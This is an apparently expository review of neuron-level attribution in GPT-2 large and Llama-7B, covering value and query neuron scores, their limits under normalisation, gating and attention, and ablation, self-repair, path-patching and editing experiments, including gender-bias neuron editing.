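The shares add up to 3, so the coefficient is 3. B has no effect despite being longer than the embedding, because it is at a right angle to the subkey. C has a negative share, so it lowers the total. Removing A lowers the total from 3 to −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the coefficient drops by 3 even though A's share is 4. Removing A and the embedding together also lowers the coefficient by 3, although their shares add up to 5.

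Yu and Ananiadou argue that the activation function usually doesn't change how upstream neurons compare with each other. This is nearly right for ReLU and a single value neuron. Removing the vector with the larger share leaves a lower coefficient than removing the one with the smaller share, unless both leave zero. The argument is weaker across several value neurons. Removing a share of 4 lowers the coefficient by 4 in a neuron whose total is 10, but by only 3 in the example neuron, whose total is 3.

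GPT-2 uses a smoother function, GELU, which dips slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs, reaching a minimum of about −0.17 at an input of about −0.75. An upstream vector that raises the total input from −3 to −0.75 therefore lowers the coefficient from almost 0 to about −0.17. The dip hardly matters for a value neuron that fires strongly, but it can reverse the sign of a query neuron's effect on one that is barely active.

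### Upstream of a feed-forward value neuron

On each prompt, Yu and Ananiadou start from the 100 feed-forward neurons with the highest log probability increase. For each value neuron, the upstream vectors are those already in the residual stream at the last position: the starting vector, the outputs of all earlier layers, and the attention output from the neuron's own layer.

For this kind of value neuron, they report the shares of whole attention and feed-forward layers rather than single neurons. Large positive and negative contributions within a layer can cancel out in its share. A layer where some neurons contribute a total of 50 and others a total of −49 has the same share as a layer where a single neuron contributes 1, but switching off part of the first layer could do far more damage.

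Much of what activates the attention neurons that write at the "is" position will be at the "France" token, so the search for individual query neurons starts from attention value neurons.

### Upstream of an attention value neuron

The starting point here is the 200 attention neurons with the highest log probability increase. Source position $p$ adds $\alpha_p\,(r \cdot x_p)$ to such a neuron's coefficient, the attention weight times the subkey's inner product with the vector there. Replacing $x_p$ with its parts gives the share of feed-forward neuron $j$ at position $p$:

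$$\alpha_p\, m_{j,p}\,(r \cdot v_j)$$

A feed-forward neuron can fire at several positions and feed many attention neurons, so this produces a large number of shares. Yu and Ananiadou combine them into a single score for each feed-forward neuron. Written out in general form, the score is

$$Q_j = \sum_k w_k \sum_p \alpha_{k,p}\, m_{j,p}\,(r_k \cdot v_j)$$

where $k$ runs over the attention value neurons and $w_k$ is the weight given to each one.

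The paper describes the combination as a weighted sum but doesn't specify the weights, which are needed to reproduce the ranking. The formula for the coefficient justifies using attention weights across positions, and leaving them out could change the ranking. Suppose one feed-forward neuron has an inner product of 2 at "France", where the head puts 60% of its attention, and another has an inner product of 5 at "of", which gets 1%. Their actual contributions are 1.2 and 0.05, but without attention weights the second neuron would rank higher. Across value neurons, the log probability increase is an obvious choice of weight because it makes the query neurons of an important value neuron count for more. Equal weights would also fit the paper's description.

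The calculation takes much less compute than ablation. In Llama-7B, pairing all 352,256 feed-forward neurons with 200 attention value neurons takes about 70 million inner products of fixed weight vectors. The coefficients and attention weights from the original run then scale the results. For a six-token prompt, this is roughly as much arithmetic as seven runs of the model, and the actual amount is lower because only neurons in earlier layers can contribute.

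### Virtual weights

A feed-forward neuron's share is the product of the coefficient $m_j$, which depends on the prompt, and $s \cdot v_j$, which depends only on the weights of the two neurons. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) calls products like $s \cdot v_j$ virtual weights. Yu cites the same paper for the idea that every layer reads from the residual stream and writes back to it.

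No weights directly connect layer 5 of a transformer to layer 20, but layer 20's input is a sum that includes layer 5's output. Multiplying layer 5's output weights by layer 20's input weights gives a matrix whose entries act like direct connection weights, each between one neuron in layer 5 and one in layer 20. A query score is one of these entries multiplied by the earlier neuron's activation on the prompt.

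A neuron with a large virtual weight to a "Paris" neuron therefore has a query score of zero if it doesn't activate on the prompt, while one with a small virtual weight can have a high score if it activates strongly.

Virtual weights are also very numerous. Llama-7B has about 121 million between the feed-forward parts of any two layers and about 60 billion over all 496 pairs of layers, roughly nine times its number of actual weights. With a prompt and a short list of value neurons, one can pick out the few virtual weights that matter for one prediction.

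The connection need not stay at one position. To connect a feed-forward neuron at "France" with a feed-forward value neuron at "is", one puts an attention head's value and output matrices between the two vectors and scales the result by the attention weight:

$$\alpha_p\, m_{j,p}\; s \cdot (W_O W_V v_j)$$

This formula covers one head. Several heads can carry parts of the same output, and each adds its own term.

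### Normalisation before the value neuron

The derivation so far treats the value neuron as if it read the residual stream directly. In practice, the model normalises the residual vector first. The equations of Yu and Ananiadou leave this step out, but the earlier preprint by Yu and colleagues dealt with it for the 16-layer model. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ the learned weights and constants of the normalisation, and $b$ the neuron's bias. The input to the activation function is then

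$$\frac{K \cdot x}{\sigma} - \frac{\mu \sum_i K_i}{\sigma} + s \cdot \beta + b$$

where $K$ is the subkey with each entry multiplied by the matching entry of $\gamma$. Yu calls it the new key.

The last two terms are the same on every prompt and belong to no upstream neuron, but they can still affect how much a share matters. If they added up to −2 in the three-neuron example, the coefficient would be 1 instead of 3. Removing the embedding, whose share is 1, would then switch the neuron off.

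The first two terms depend on the residual vector. Yu and colleagues compared their sum with the inner product $K \cdot x$ and found that the relationship was roughly linear. They concluded that the inner product of an upstream vector with $K$ reasonably approximates that vector's contribution.

Part of this step is exact, because the mean is a sum over the entries of $x$ and so also splits among the upstream vectors. Subtracting the average entry of $K$ from each of its entries fully accounts for the second term. Llama's normalisation doesn't subtract the mean and has no $\beta$, so it doesn't need this correction. Multiplying by $\gamma$ is essential in both models because it changes the direction of the key, and therefore which upstream vectors match it.

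The remaining step is the division by $\sigma$. If we fix $\sigma$ at its value from the original run, the shares add up exactly. All upstream vectors at one position are divided by the same number, so the ranking for one feed-forward value neuron is the same with or without the division. For an attention value neuron, however, each source position has its own $\sigma$. The same output contributes less at a position where the residual vector is longer, so summing inner products across positions without dividing by $\sigma$ gives too much weight to positions with longer residual vectors.

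A fixed $\sigma$ also hides the effect a neuron has on the value neuron by changing $\sigma$. In the three-neuron example, the residual vector is (1, 2, 2). If we normalise it as Llama does, leaving out the learned weights, we divide by 1.73, the root mean square of its entries. The coefficient is then 3 / 1.73, or 1.73. Removing B shortens the residual vector, so the divisor falls to 1.19 and the coefficient rises to 2.52. B therefore lowers the coefficient, even though its share is zero.

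The effect is large here because the vectors have only three dimensions and B contributes much of the length. A single neuron in Llama-7B usually contributes very little to the length of a 4,096-dimensional vector. The risk is greater for whole layers and for neurons with unusually large outputs. The straight-line plot doesn't show how large the effect is, because it compares complete residual vectors before and after normalisation, with nothing removed.

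### Passing credit from value neurons to query neurons

An inner product measures how much an upstream vector contributes to a value neuron's coefficient, but not how much it contributes to the prediction. To estimate its contribution to the prediction, Yu and colleagues divided the value neuron's log probability increase among its upstream vectors in proportion to their inner products. If the increase is 5 and one of two upstream vectors has twice the inner product of the other, they receive 3.33 and 1.67.

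When some shares are negative, a neuron can get more credit than there was to divide. In the three-neuron example, a contribution of 5 would give A 6.67, the embedding 1.67, B nothing and C −3.33. A gets more than 5 because the credits must add up to 5 and C's is negative. If C's share were −4.9, the total of the shares would fall to 0.1 and A's credit would rise to 200. Proportional credit is therefore unreliable for value neurons that barely fire.

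Dividing by the total does solve a problem with signs. When an attention neuron promotes "Paris" with a coefficient of −3, the upstream vectors that help have negative inner products, and dividing by a negative total gives them positive credit. Yu and Ananiadou say more simply that the vector with the larger inner product is more helpful, but this is correct only when the value neuron's coefficient is positive. Their method could still handle both cases if the weights in the weighted sum account for the sign.

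Query neurons can also help the target by weakening neurons that oppose it. Yu describes a test on the feed-forward part of layer 13 in the 16-layer model (layers 0 to 15). The test summed the inner products of each earlier layer's output with the keys of both the helpful and the unhelpful neurons in layer 13. Attention layers usually had positive scores, which he interprets as strengthening the helpful neurons. Feed-forward layers more often seemed to help by reducing or reversing the effect of unhelpful ones.

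A search that starts from the top value neurons will miss the help that comes from dampening neurons that lower the target's probability. This help could be substantial, since the negative scores of feed-forward neurons in Llama-7B nearly cancel the positive ones. A more complete method would include the neurons with negative scores and credit whatever dampens them.

Yu mentions two ways of computing the score across layers, direct and iterative, which differ in how far back they trace. A direct score counts only what an upstream neuron itself adds to the value neuron's input. An iterative score repeats the division by splitting a query neuron's score among the neurons that activated it.

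Suppose a value neuron in layer 13 contributes 5. A neuron in layer 8 supplies 60% of its input, and a neuron in layer 2 supplies 20%. Direct scoring gives these two neurons scores of 3 and 1. If the layer 2 neuron also supplies half the input of the layer 8 neuron, iterative scoring adds half of the layer 8 neuron's score to the layer 2 neuron's score, raising it from 1 to 2.5.

The iterative version can find neurons that never interact directly with a value neuron, but it tends to move credit towards the early layers. With no stopping rule, nearly all the credit would end up with the token embeddings, since the model computes everything else from them and its fixed weights. Errors also accumulate, because each step ignores the activation function. On the Paris prompt, Yu found that the feed-forward neurons with the highest query scores were mainly in layers 0 to 3. A direct score is better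 evidence for this pattern than an iterative score, which favours early layers by design.

### Gated neurons in Llama

In Llama, a feed-forward neuron's coefficient is the gated product $(x \cdot u)\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x \cdot g)$. Each inner product can be split into shares from upstream neurons, but the coefficient can't. An upstream neuron can raise one inner product and lower the other, so its effect on the coefficient depends on the other neurons' shares.

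Suppose two upstream outputs, D and E, make up the whole input of a gated value neuron. D's inner products with $u$ and $g$ are 2 and 1, and E's are −1 and 3. The totals are 1 and 4, which gives a coefficient of 3.93. The table compares several possible query scores with the effect of removing each output.

| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product with $u$ | 2 | −1 |
| Inner product with $g$ | 1 | 3 |
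| Share of the coefficient with the gate held fixed | 7.86 | −3.93 |
| Gradient of the coefficient times the output | 8.91 | −0.77 |
| Actual fall in the coefficient on removal | 6.79 | 2.47 |

Both outputs help, D more than E. Using $u$ alone makes E look harmful, and using $g$ alone makes it look three times as helpful as D. E lowers the first product but opens the gate by more than enough to compensate. Removing D changes the coefficient from 3.93 to −2.86, so a value neuron that had been promoting "Paris" would now suppress it.

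Holding the gate fixed gives shares that add up exactly to the coefficient, but it gives E no credit for opening the gate. The gradient measures how the coefficient responds to a very small change in the input, including any change in the gate. For an active neuron with one subkey and ReLU, it gives the same result as the ordinary query score. It misestimates E's effect here because removing half of the neuron's inputs is a large change. In a real model, where one upstream neuron supplies only a small part of the input, the gradient should be much closer to the actual effect.

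*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a pipeline that also uses gradients to trace circuits through feed-forward neurons.

Yu and Ananiadou don't say which of Llama's two sets of input weights replaces the single subkey in their score. This leaves some doubt about which layers activate the feed-forward value neurons in Llama-7B, because that analysis needs the subkey of a gated neuron. There is less doubt about the 1,000 query neurons they select for each prompt, because those are feed-forward neurons that activate attention neurons, which have no gate. The query neurons themselves are gated, but the score needs only their outputs, which one can read from the run.

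### Changes in where a head attends

For attention value neurons, the query score's larger omission is the effect of upstream neurons on the attention weights, which the score holds fixed at their values from the run.

Suppose a head puts 20% of its attention on "France", and the vector there has an inner product of 3 with the value neuron's subkey. That position contributes 0.6 to the value neuron's coefficient. One upstream neuron supplies 1 of the 3, and removing it lowers the contribution to 0.4. A second neuron supplies none of the 3, so its query score is zero, but it adds 2 to the head's raw attention score for "France". Removing it lowers the attention weight from 20% to 3.3% and the contribution from 0.6 to 0.1, a drop two and a half times as large as the one from removing the first neuron.

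Such a neuron might be at a position other than "France". A head calculates each raw attention score from two vectors, one at the position making the prediction and one at the source position. A neuron at "is" can therefore change the head's attention scores without adding anything to the vector that the head copies. Neurons at other positions can also matter because the attention weights sum to one, so raising the score for "capital" lowers the weight on "France".

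We can extend the query score to attention. If we keep the vector at "is" fixed, the raw score for "France" is linear in the vector at "France", so we can split the score into a share for each upstream output at that position. We can do the same for the outputs at "is" by keeping the vector at "France" fixed. But we can't simply add these shares to the ordinary query scores, because their effect on the coefficient depends on the raw scores of all other positions.

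One way to compare the two routes is to remove an upstream vector and recompute the attention neuron's output twice, once with the original attention weights and once with new ones. Yu did this with whole layers on the Paris prompt, and the results suggested that earlier layers mattered more for the attention weights than for the content the heads copied. If that is common, the query score misses a large part of what activates attention value neurons.

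### From a high score to an effect on the prediction

Even a complete account of a value neuron's inputs would not give the causal effect of a query neuron. The score holds every other upstream output fixed, but removing the query neuron would change many of them. In the three-neuron example, suppose A's neuron also causes C's neuron to fire. Removing A then removes C as well, so the total goes from 3 to 1 and the coefficient drops by 2 instead of 3. If A's neuron instead activated other neurons that raise the coefficient, removing it would lower the coefficient by more than its score suggests.

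The query neuron's effect on the target token is also uncertain. A query neuron that provides input to a value neuron specific to "Paris" may also provide input to neurons that respond to capital cities in general, some of which will raise the logit of "London". The log probability increase accounts for competing tokens for each value neuron, but the query score covers only the listed value neurons. It therefore misses the query neuron's effect on the hundreds of thousands of others, some of which may lower the probability of "Paris".

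Query scores take little compute to calculate and are best treated as a way to choose candidates for a causal test. A high score means that a neuron sends a strong signal to important value neurons on a given prompt, but it doesn't establish that the prediction depends on that signal. Yu and Ananiadou therefore also switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring query neurons for each prompt and ran the models again.

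## Testing the neurons by switching them off

Yu and Ananiadou tested both scores by ablation. For each sentence, they set the parameters of the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

### The two main ablations

In the first test, Yu and Ananiadou removed the 200 attention value neurons and 100 feed-forward value neurons with the highest log probability increase. In the second, they removed the 1,000 feed-forward query neurons with the highest query scores for the attention value neurons. As a control for each test, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows how far the MRR and probability of the correct token fell, as a percentage of their original values.

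| | GPT-2 large | Llama-7B | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 value neurons: fall in MRR | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.22% |
| 300 value neurons: fall in probability | 99.2% | 99.6% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 query neurons: fall in MRR | 92% | 87% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 query neurons: fall in probability | 95% | 95% | 1.1% |

The 300 value neurons make up 0.13% of all neurons in GPT-2 large and 0.06% in Llama-7B, and the 1,000 query neurons make up 0.43% and 0.21%, respectively. For each control, Yu and Ananiadou give one pair of figures but don't name the model.

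In the earlier ten-neuron test on Llama-7B, the correct token started with an average probability of 21.5% and an MRR of 0.551. If the drops apply to those averages, removing the value neurons lowers the probability to about 0.1% and the MRR to about 0.017, the MRR of a token that ranks 59th on every prompt. Removing the query neurons lowers the probability to about 1% and the MRR to about 0.07, equivalent to ranking about 14th on every prompt.

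One sentence in the paper's appendix C gives different figures for the value neurons, with falls of 91.1% and 98.7% in GPT-2 large and 88.4% and 97.1% in Llama-7B. These don't match the appendix's table, where MRR falls by 96% to 98% for every type of answer in both models. The table agrees with the main text, so the table's figures are probably right.

The effect of removing query neurons varies more. In Llama-7B, MRR falls by between 78% for languages and 94% for months. In GPT-2 large, it falls by between 83% for months and 98% for capitals. A minority of the 1,000 removed neurons also rank among the top 1,000 value neurons, so part of the damage could come from losing their direct effect on the answer. However, most of the removed neurons have little direct effect.

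### How much the comparison with random neurons shows

On their project page, Yu and Ananiadou write that the results "prove that our method can identify the important neurons for the final prediction". The tests show that each selected group contains neurons the model needs, at least when their values are replaced with zero. They don't show that every neuron in the group matters, or that 300 is the smallest number that would have this effect.

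The random control shows that removing just any 300 or 1,000 neurons doesn't break the model. This is a weak test, because most neurons contribute very little on a given prompt, and a random set of 300 would include, on average, less than one of the 300 selected value neurons. A stronger control would remove equally active neurons from the same layers that have low scores for the target. In the ten-neuron test, which is similar but smaller, removing the ten feed-forward neurons with the largest coefficients in Llama-7B raised the correct token's average probability from 21.5% to 22.9%. High activity alone therefore doesn't explain the effect of removing the highest-scoring value neurons.

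Selecting neurons separately for each sentence also makes a large fall likely. For language answers in Llama-7B, the scores of the 300 value neurons add up to 11.4. The scores are only roughly additive, but losing even half of that total would divide the probability of the correct token by about 300, so near-total falls are expected. Such falls confirm that the scores measure something real, but they don't show that the same neurons would matter for a differently worded question about the same fact.

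A bigger gap is that Yu and Ananiadou don't report how removing neurons affects unrelated predictions, though they did run such a check for whole attention heads. Without the same check for neurons, we can't tell a neuron that helps to recall "Paris" from one that the model needs for every prediction.

Their later work suggests that this matters for query neurons. In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025), Yu and Ananiadou applied the two scores to Llama-7B with prompts such as "The nurse is a". Some of the highest-ranking query neurons were in layers 1 and 2 and fired at the start token, a marker placed before every prompt. These neurons can't be responding to "nurse", because the model processes each position without access to later ones. Yu and Ananiadou call them general neurons. Setting two of them to zero cut the model's accuracy from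 63.5% to 31.5% on a reading comprehension test and from 51.9% to 7.5% on arithmetic.

If the 1,000 query neurons in the 2024 test included these two, the pair could have caused much of the damage in Llama-7B. The evidence on whether they were included is mixed. An example on the project page lists the start token among the prompt's positions, so the search probably covered it. But for languages, capitals and countries, only one query neuron ranked in the top 300 on more than half of the sentences. At least one of the two general neurons must therefore usually have ranked below the top 300, though it could still have been in the top 1,000. Repeating the test without neurons that fire mainly at the start token would show how much of the effect depends on them.

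### Replacement values

Setting neurons to zero can create internal states that no prompt would produce, and later layers may respond unpredictably. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the output of an attention head in Pythia-160M with zeros, with the head's average output, or with its output on unrelated text. Among the tokens where the head contributed most to the correct prediction, the divisor in the final normalisation shrank on 100% with zeros, 98.75% with the average and 90.66% with the output on unrelated text.

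A smaller divisor makes all the remaining logits larger, which can partly make up for the lost contribution even if no later layer responds. For another head in the same model, this effect was sometimes so strong that zeroing the head raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had contributed positively to it. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zeros or keeping the normalisation fixed during ablation.

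Replacing a neuron's activation with its activation on a related prompt is more informative, because it can show what the neuron contributes as well as whether the model needs it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) does this with questions that require two steps. In one, the model must identify the main character of *The Lion King*, Simba, and then reach the answer, Scar. For each question, the researchers replaced the activations of 12 chosen neurons with their activations on a simpler question that asks only for the result of the first step, which is Simba in this example.

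This changed the answer for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons in the same way never changed the answer. The new activations typically raised the logit of the intermediate answer ("Simba") by 4.1 and lowered that of the final answer ("Scar") by 3.7. Setting the activations to zero instead lowered the final answer's logit by 5.4 but raised the intermediate answer's by only 2.7.

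Yu and Ananiadou measure only what happens to the correct token, so their test can't distinguish a model that now answers "London" from one that produces nonsense.

### Compensation by later layers

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because later layers may compensate for its absence. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output at the last position with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of all later layers on the model's top prediction changed.

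Later layers compensated for ablated layers in two ways. In some cases, a later attention layer took over. Ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, made layer 20 contribute much more. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Late feed-forward layers that normally lower the score of the top prediction also compensated, by suppressing that token less when an earlier layer stopped promoting it. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

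Those experiments removed whole layers, but Rushing and Nanda found compensation for single attention heads too, in several families of models. They calculate the repair as the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. The repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect. They estimate that normalisation compensates for very roughly 30% of a head's direct effect.

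A single neuron can also make up for part of the effect of a removed attention head. Rushing and Nanda removed a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B and looked at the 11,008 feed-forward neurons in the last layer. On more than 40% of the tokens where the head mattered most, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. They examined such neurons more closely in Pythia-160M. Most had been lowering the correct token's score, and lowered it less once the head was removed. Which neurons did this depended on the prompt.

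Compensation by other neurons doesn't undermine the two main ablations, since the correct answer almost disappeared anyway. It is a bigger problem when removing one neuron or a few, because a small effect could mean either that those neurons contributed little or that others made up for their loss. Ablation is therefore a poor way to rank single neurons by how much they contribute when the model runs normally.

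Layers also counteract each other in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral, the similarity averaged about −0.2, so each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

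The correction was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, so it could affect many query neurons. The query score counts an early neuron's full signal, even if the next layer cancels part of it. Removing the neuron may then lower the value neuron's coefficient by less than expected from the score, as in the three-neuron example. Patrawala and colleagues studied Llama 3, and the original Llama-7B may behave differently.

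### Testing whether query neurons act through value neurons

Removing 1,000 query neurons measures their total effect, whichever route it takes. To confirm the query role, one has to show that the effect passes through the value neurons, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model normally, and record the probability of "Paris" and the coefficients of the value neurons.
2. Set the query neurons to zero, run the model again and record the same quantities. If the neurons really are query neurons, the value neurons' coefficients should fall.
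3. Keep the query neurons at zero, but hold the value neurons' coefficients at their values from the first run. If the effect passes through the value neurons, most of the lost probability should return.

The table shows what this might look like with invented numbers.

| Run | Query neurons | Value neurons' coefficients | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Normal | 40% |
| 2 | Zero | Free to change | 2% |
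| 3 | Zero | Held at their values from run 1 | 30% |

The log probability falls by 3.00 from the first run to the second. The third run recovers 2.71 of that, so about 90% of the effect passes through the value neurons. If the probability in the third run had been only 4%, the run would have recovered 23% of the drop, and most of the effect would have bypassed the value neurons. An attention neuron's coefficient includes the attention weight, so holding it fixed also accounts for changes in where the head attends.

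To show that the query neurons are specific to "Paris", one would also need to check that the value neurons' coefficients fall by more than those of other active neurons. Otherwise, general neurons could pass the switching-off test, because removing them disturbs the value neurons along with many other parts of the model.

Path patching can test a single connection by changing what one component receives from another while keeping the rest of its input the same. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains how this distinguishes two cases that look identical in ordinary ablation. In one, an early component affects the output only through a later one. In the other, the early component affects the output directly, and the later one reads its signal and strengthens or weakens the result. A neuron that is both a query neuron and a value neuron would fit the second case. *Localizing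 Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) notes that earlier work on transformers had intervened on individual neurons and heads without considering the paths between them.

Yu and Ananiadou's 2025 paper carries out the first half of the test on one arithmetic prompt. Llama-7B normally completes "3+5=" with "8", but it answers "1" when the two general neurons in layer 2 are set to zero. The table shows how the coefficients of four later feed-forward neurons changed.

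| Neuron | Tokens it favours | Coefficient before | Coefficient after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, neuron 2258 | "fifth", "five" | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Layer 12, neuron 4072 | "three", "3" | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Layer 19, neuron 5769 | "eight", "8" | 3.79 | 0.48 |
| Layer 25, neuron 7164 | "six", "eight" | 8.43 | 3.97 |

For comparison, Yu and Ananiadou edited a layer 4 neuron they had found on the nurse prompt. The coefficients of the layer 11 and layer 12 neurons changed by only 0.8% on average, and the answer stayed "8".

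This is direct evidence that early neurons can control the coefficients of later neurons that favour the answer. A complete test would also restore the coefficients to 3.79 and 8.43 and check whether "8" returns. Because the two neurons affect so many tasks, we can learn little from the experiment about the far more numerous query neurons that respond to the content of a question.

### Whether finding a neuron shows where to edit

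People who want to correct a fact or remove a bias in a model often assume that they should edit the part that stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption for whole feed-forward layers in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023).

They used causal tracing to locate facts. This method adds random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original internal vectors one place at a time and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. They edited facts mainly with ROME, which changes the output weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new, false answer.

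Across 652 facts, the tracing results barely predicted which edits would succeed. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and the tracing results added only 0.1 percentage points to that. On their own, they explained 1.6%. Edits in layer 6 achieved on average 99% of the maximum possible increase in the new answer's probability, even though tracing placed many facts in other layers.

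An edit can therefore succeed at a place that tracing doesn't identify, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues' result shows why one also has to try editing elsewhere. It doesn't show that value neurons are poor targets for editing, because they studied layers and used a different method to locate facts. Random neurons are a weak comparison because hardly anyone would expect editing them to work.

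In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined a method that uses gradients to find two to five feed-forward neurons, known as knowledge neurons, that supposedly store a fact. They applied it to grammar in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. In phrases such as "those horses", the method found one neuron associated with singular words and another with plural ones. Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely.

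The neurons seemed as localised as those for facts, but editing them rarely changed what the model chose. Editing overturned at most 5.2% of choices across four kinds of agreement between words like "those" and their nouns. Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which such edits for facts succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Removing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. That word can describe a singular noun but appears more often with plural ones, so the neuron seems to reflect which words occur together as well as a rule of grammar.

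Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a model-editing method. After they used it to edit GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but when a sentence began with "Rome", it still called Rome the capital of Italy. They conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

The weak effect of removing a few knowledge neurons is consistent with the near-total effect of removing 300 value neurons, because contributions are spread over many neurons and removing more of them should have a larger effect. But the test for ROME's edits applies equally to value neurons. Someone who wants to remove a fact would need to check that the same 300 neurons also matter for "France's capital is" and for questions that use the fact indirectly, and that the model can still recall the capital of Japan.

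### Editing gender-bias neurons

Yu and Ananiadou's work on gender bias also checks the model's other abilities, which the 2024 ablations did not. An early version of this work appears in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024), which compares neuron scores on the prompts "A woman works as a" and "A man works as a". One feed-forward neuron in layer 19 raises the probability of profession names. Its coefficient was 3.39 on the first prompt and 0.14 on the second, so it raised the probability of "nurse" much more on the first.

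The 2025 paper identifies neurons that distinguish "The nurse is a" from "The guard is a" in Llama-7B. They include query neurons in layers 11 and 14, an attention value neuron in layer 18 and a feed-forward value neuron in layer 20. Each neuron's coefficient has opposite signs on the two prompts. For example, the attention neuron promotes words such as "himself" and "gentleman" when its coefficient is positive. The coefficient is 0.38 on the guard prompt and −0.41 on the nurse prompt, so the neuron promotes male words for the guard and female words for the nurse.

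For the editing experiment, Yu and Ananiadou selected one set of 50 neurons to use on every prompt. They began with the top 50 each of feed-forward value neurons, attention value neurons and feed-forward query neurons, and excluded any that mattered mainly at the start token. They then masked the remaining neurons one at a time and used the effects on gender bias and arithmetic to choose the final 50. They call this interpretable neuron editing.

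The table compares it with three alternatives in Llama-7B: editing the top 50 neurons chosen by the original 2024 scores alone, editing the 50 neurons with the largest coefficients, and fine-tuning the model on sentences that reverse the stereotypes. A higher StereoSet score and a lower WinoGender score indicate less bias. The other four rows give percent accuracy on general tasks.

| | Original model | Interpretable neuron editing | 2024 scores alone | Largest coefficients | Fine-tuning |
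|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 58.5 | 61.6 | 70.4 | 62.8 | 65.3 |
| WinoGender | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 53.2 | 68.3 | 76.6 |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 70.7 | 70.5 | 25.4 | 50.7 | 62.6 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 63.5 | 63.5 | 28.5 | 31.5 | 55.5 |
| Arithmetic | 51.9 | 52.0 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 54.2 |

Editing the neurons chosen by the 2024 scores alone reduced both measures of bias, but it also ruined the model. The edited model scored only slightly above chance, which is about 50% on PIQA and about 25% on ARC Easy and RACE. The bias scores alone would not have revealed this damage, and they may have improved partly because the model could no longer distinguish "The nurse is a man" from "The nurse is a woman".

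The general neurons probably caused much of the damage. They ranked among the top ten in the combined results from 1,000 bias prompts, so averaging over more prompts didn't filter them out. Editing the neurons with the largest coefficients gave almost the same reading and arithmetic scores as removing the two general neurons alone.

Interpretable neuron editing preserved the model's general abilities but reduced bias only modestly, lowering the WinoGender score by 15%. Fine-tuning lowered the score by 34% but also reduced accuracy on ARC Easy and RACE by about eight percentage points each. The arithmetic result is less independent than the others because Yu and Ananiadou used arithmetic prompts to choose the neurons.

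The pattern was similar in Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama. Interpretable neuron editing lowered the WinoGender score from 1.16 to 1.05 and left reading comprehension at about 66%. Using the 2024 scores alone lowered the WinoGender score much further, to 0.22, but reading comprehension fell to 27.5%.

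## Which layers hold value neurons and query neurons

Value neurons for factual answers lie mostly in the later layers, and the query neurons that activate them lie earlier. The distance between them depends on the model and the kind of value neuron. In GPT-2 large, some of the strongest query neurons are in the first four layers, while in Llama-7B most are near the middle of the network or later.

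Layer numbers start from 0, so GPT-2 large has layers 0 to 35 and Llama-7B has layers 0 to 31.

### GPT-2 large and Llama-7B

Yu and Ananiadou (2024) ranked the layers of both models by log probability increase for each type of answer, and the top ten were all deep layers. They identified the query layers using inner products with the subkeys of the top value neurons.

| | GPT-2 large | Llama-7B |
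|---|---|---|
| Layers that raise the answer's probability most | Deep layers, for example attention 26 and 30 | Deep layers, for example attention 23 for languages, capitals and countries |
| Layers that activate feed-forward value neurons most | Mostly medium-deep attention layers | Mostly medium-deep attention layers |
| Feed-forward layers that activate attention value neurons most | Layers 0 to 3 rank high | Mainly layers 12 to 25 |

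Several of the attention layers that activate feed-forward value neurons also contribute directly to the answer. This makes sense for the Paris prompt, because the feed-forward neurons at "is" have little relevant input until attention brings information from "France", and that information may already make "Paris" more likely.

The two models differ most in the last row. Layers 12 to 25 of Llama-7B are about 39% to 81% of the way through the network. Yu and Ananiadou later described query neurons in general as lying in shallow layers, which fits GPT-2 large better than Llama-7B.

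In both models, neurons that are only query neurons become scarcer from about 60% depth (around layer 21 in GPT-2 large and layer 19 in Llama-7B). Neurons beyond that point can still be both value neurons and query neurons.

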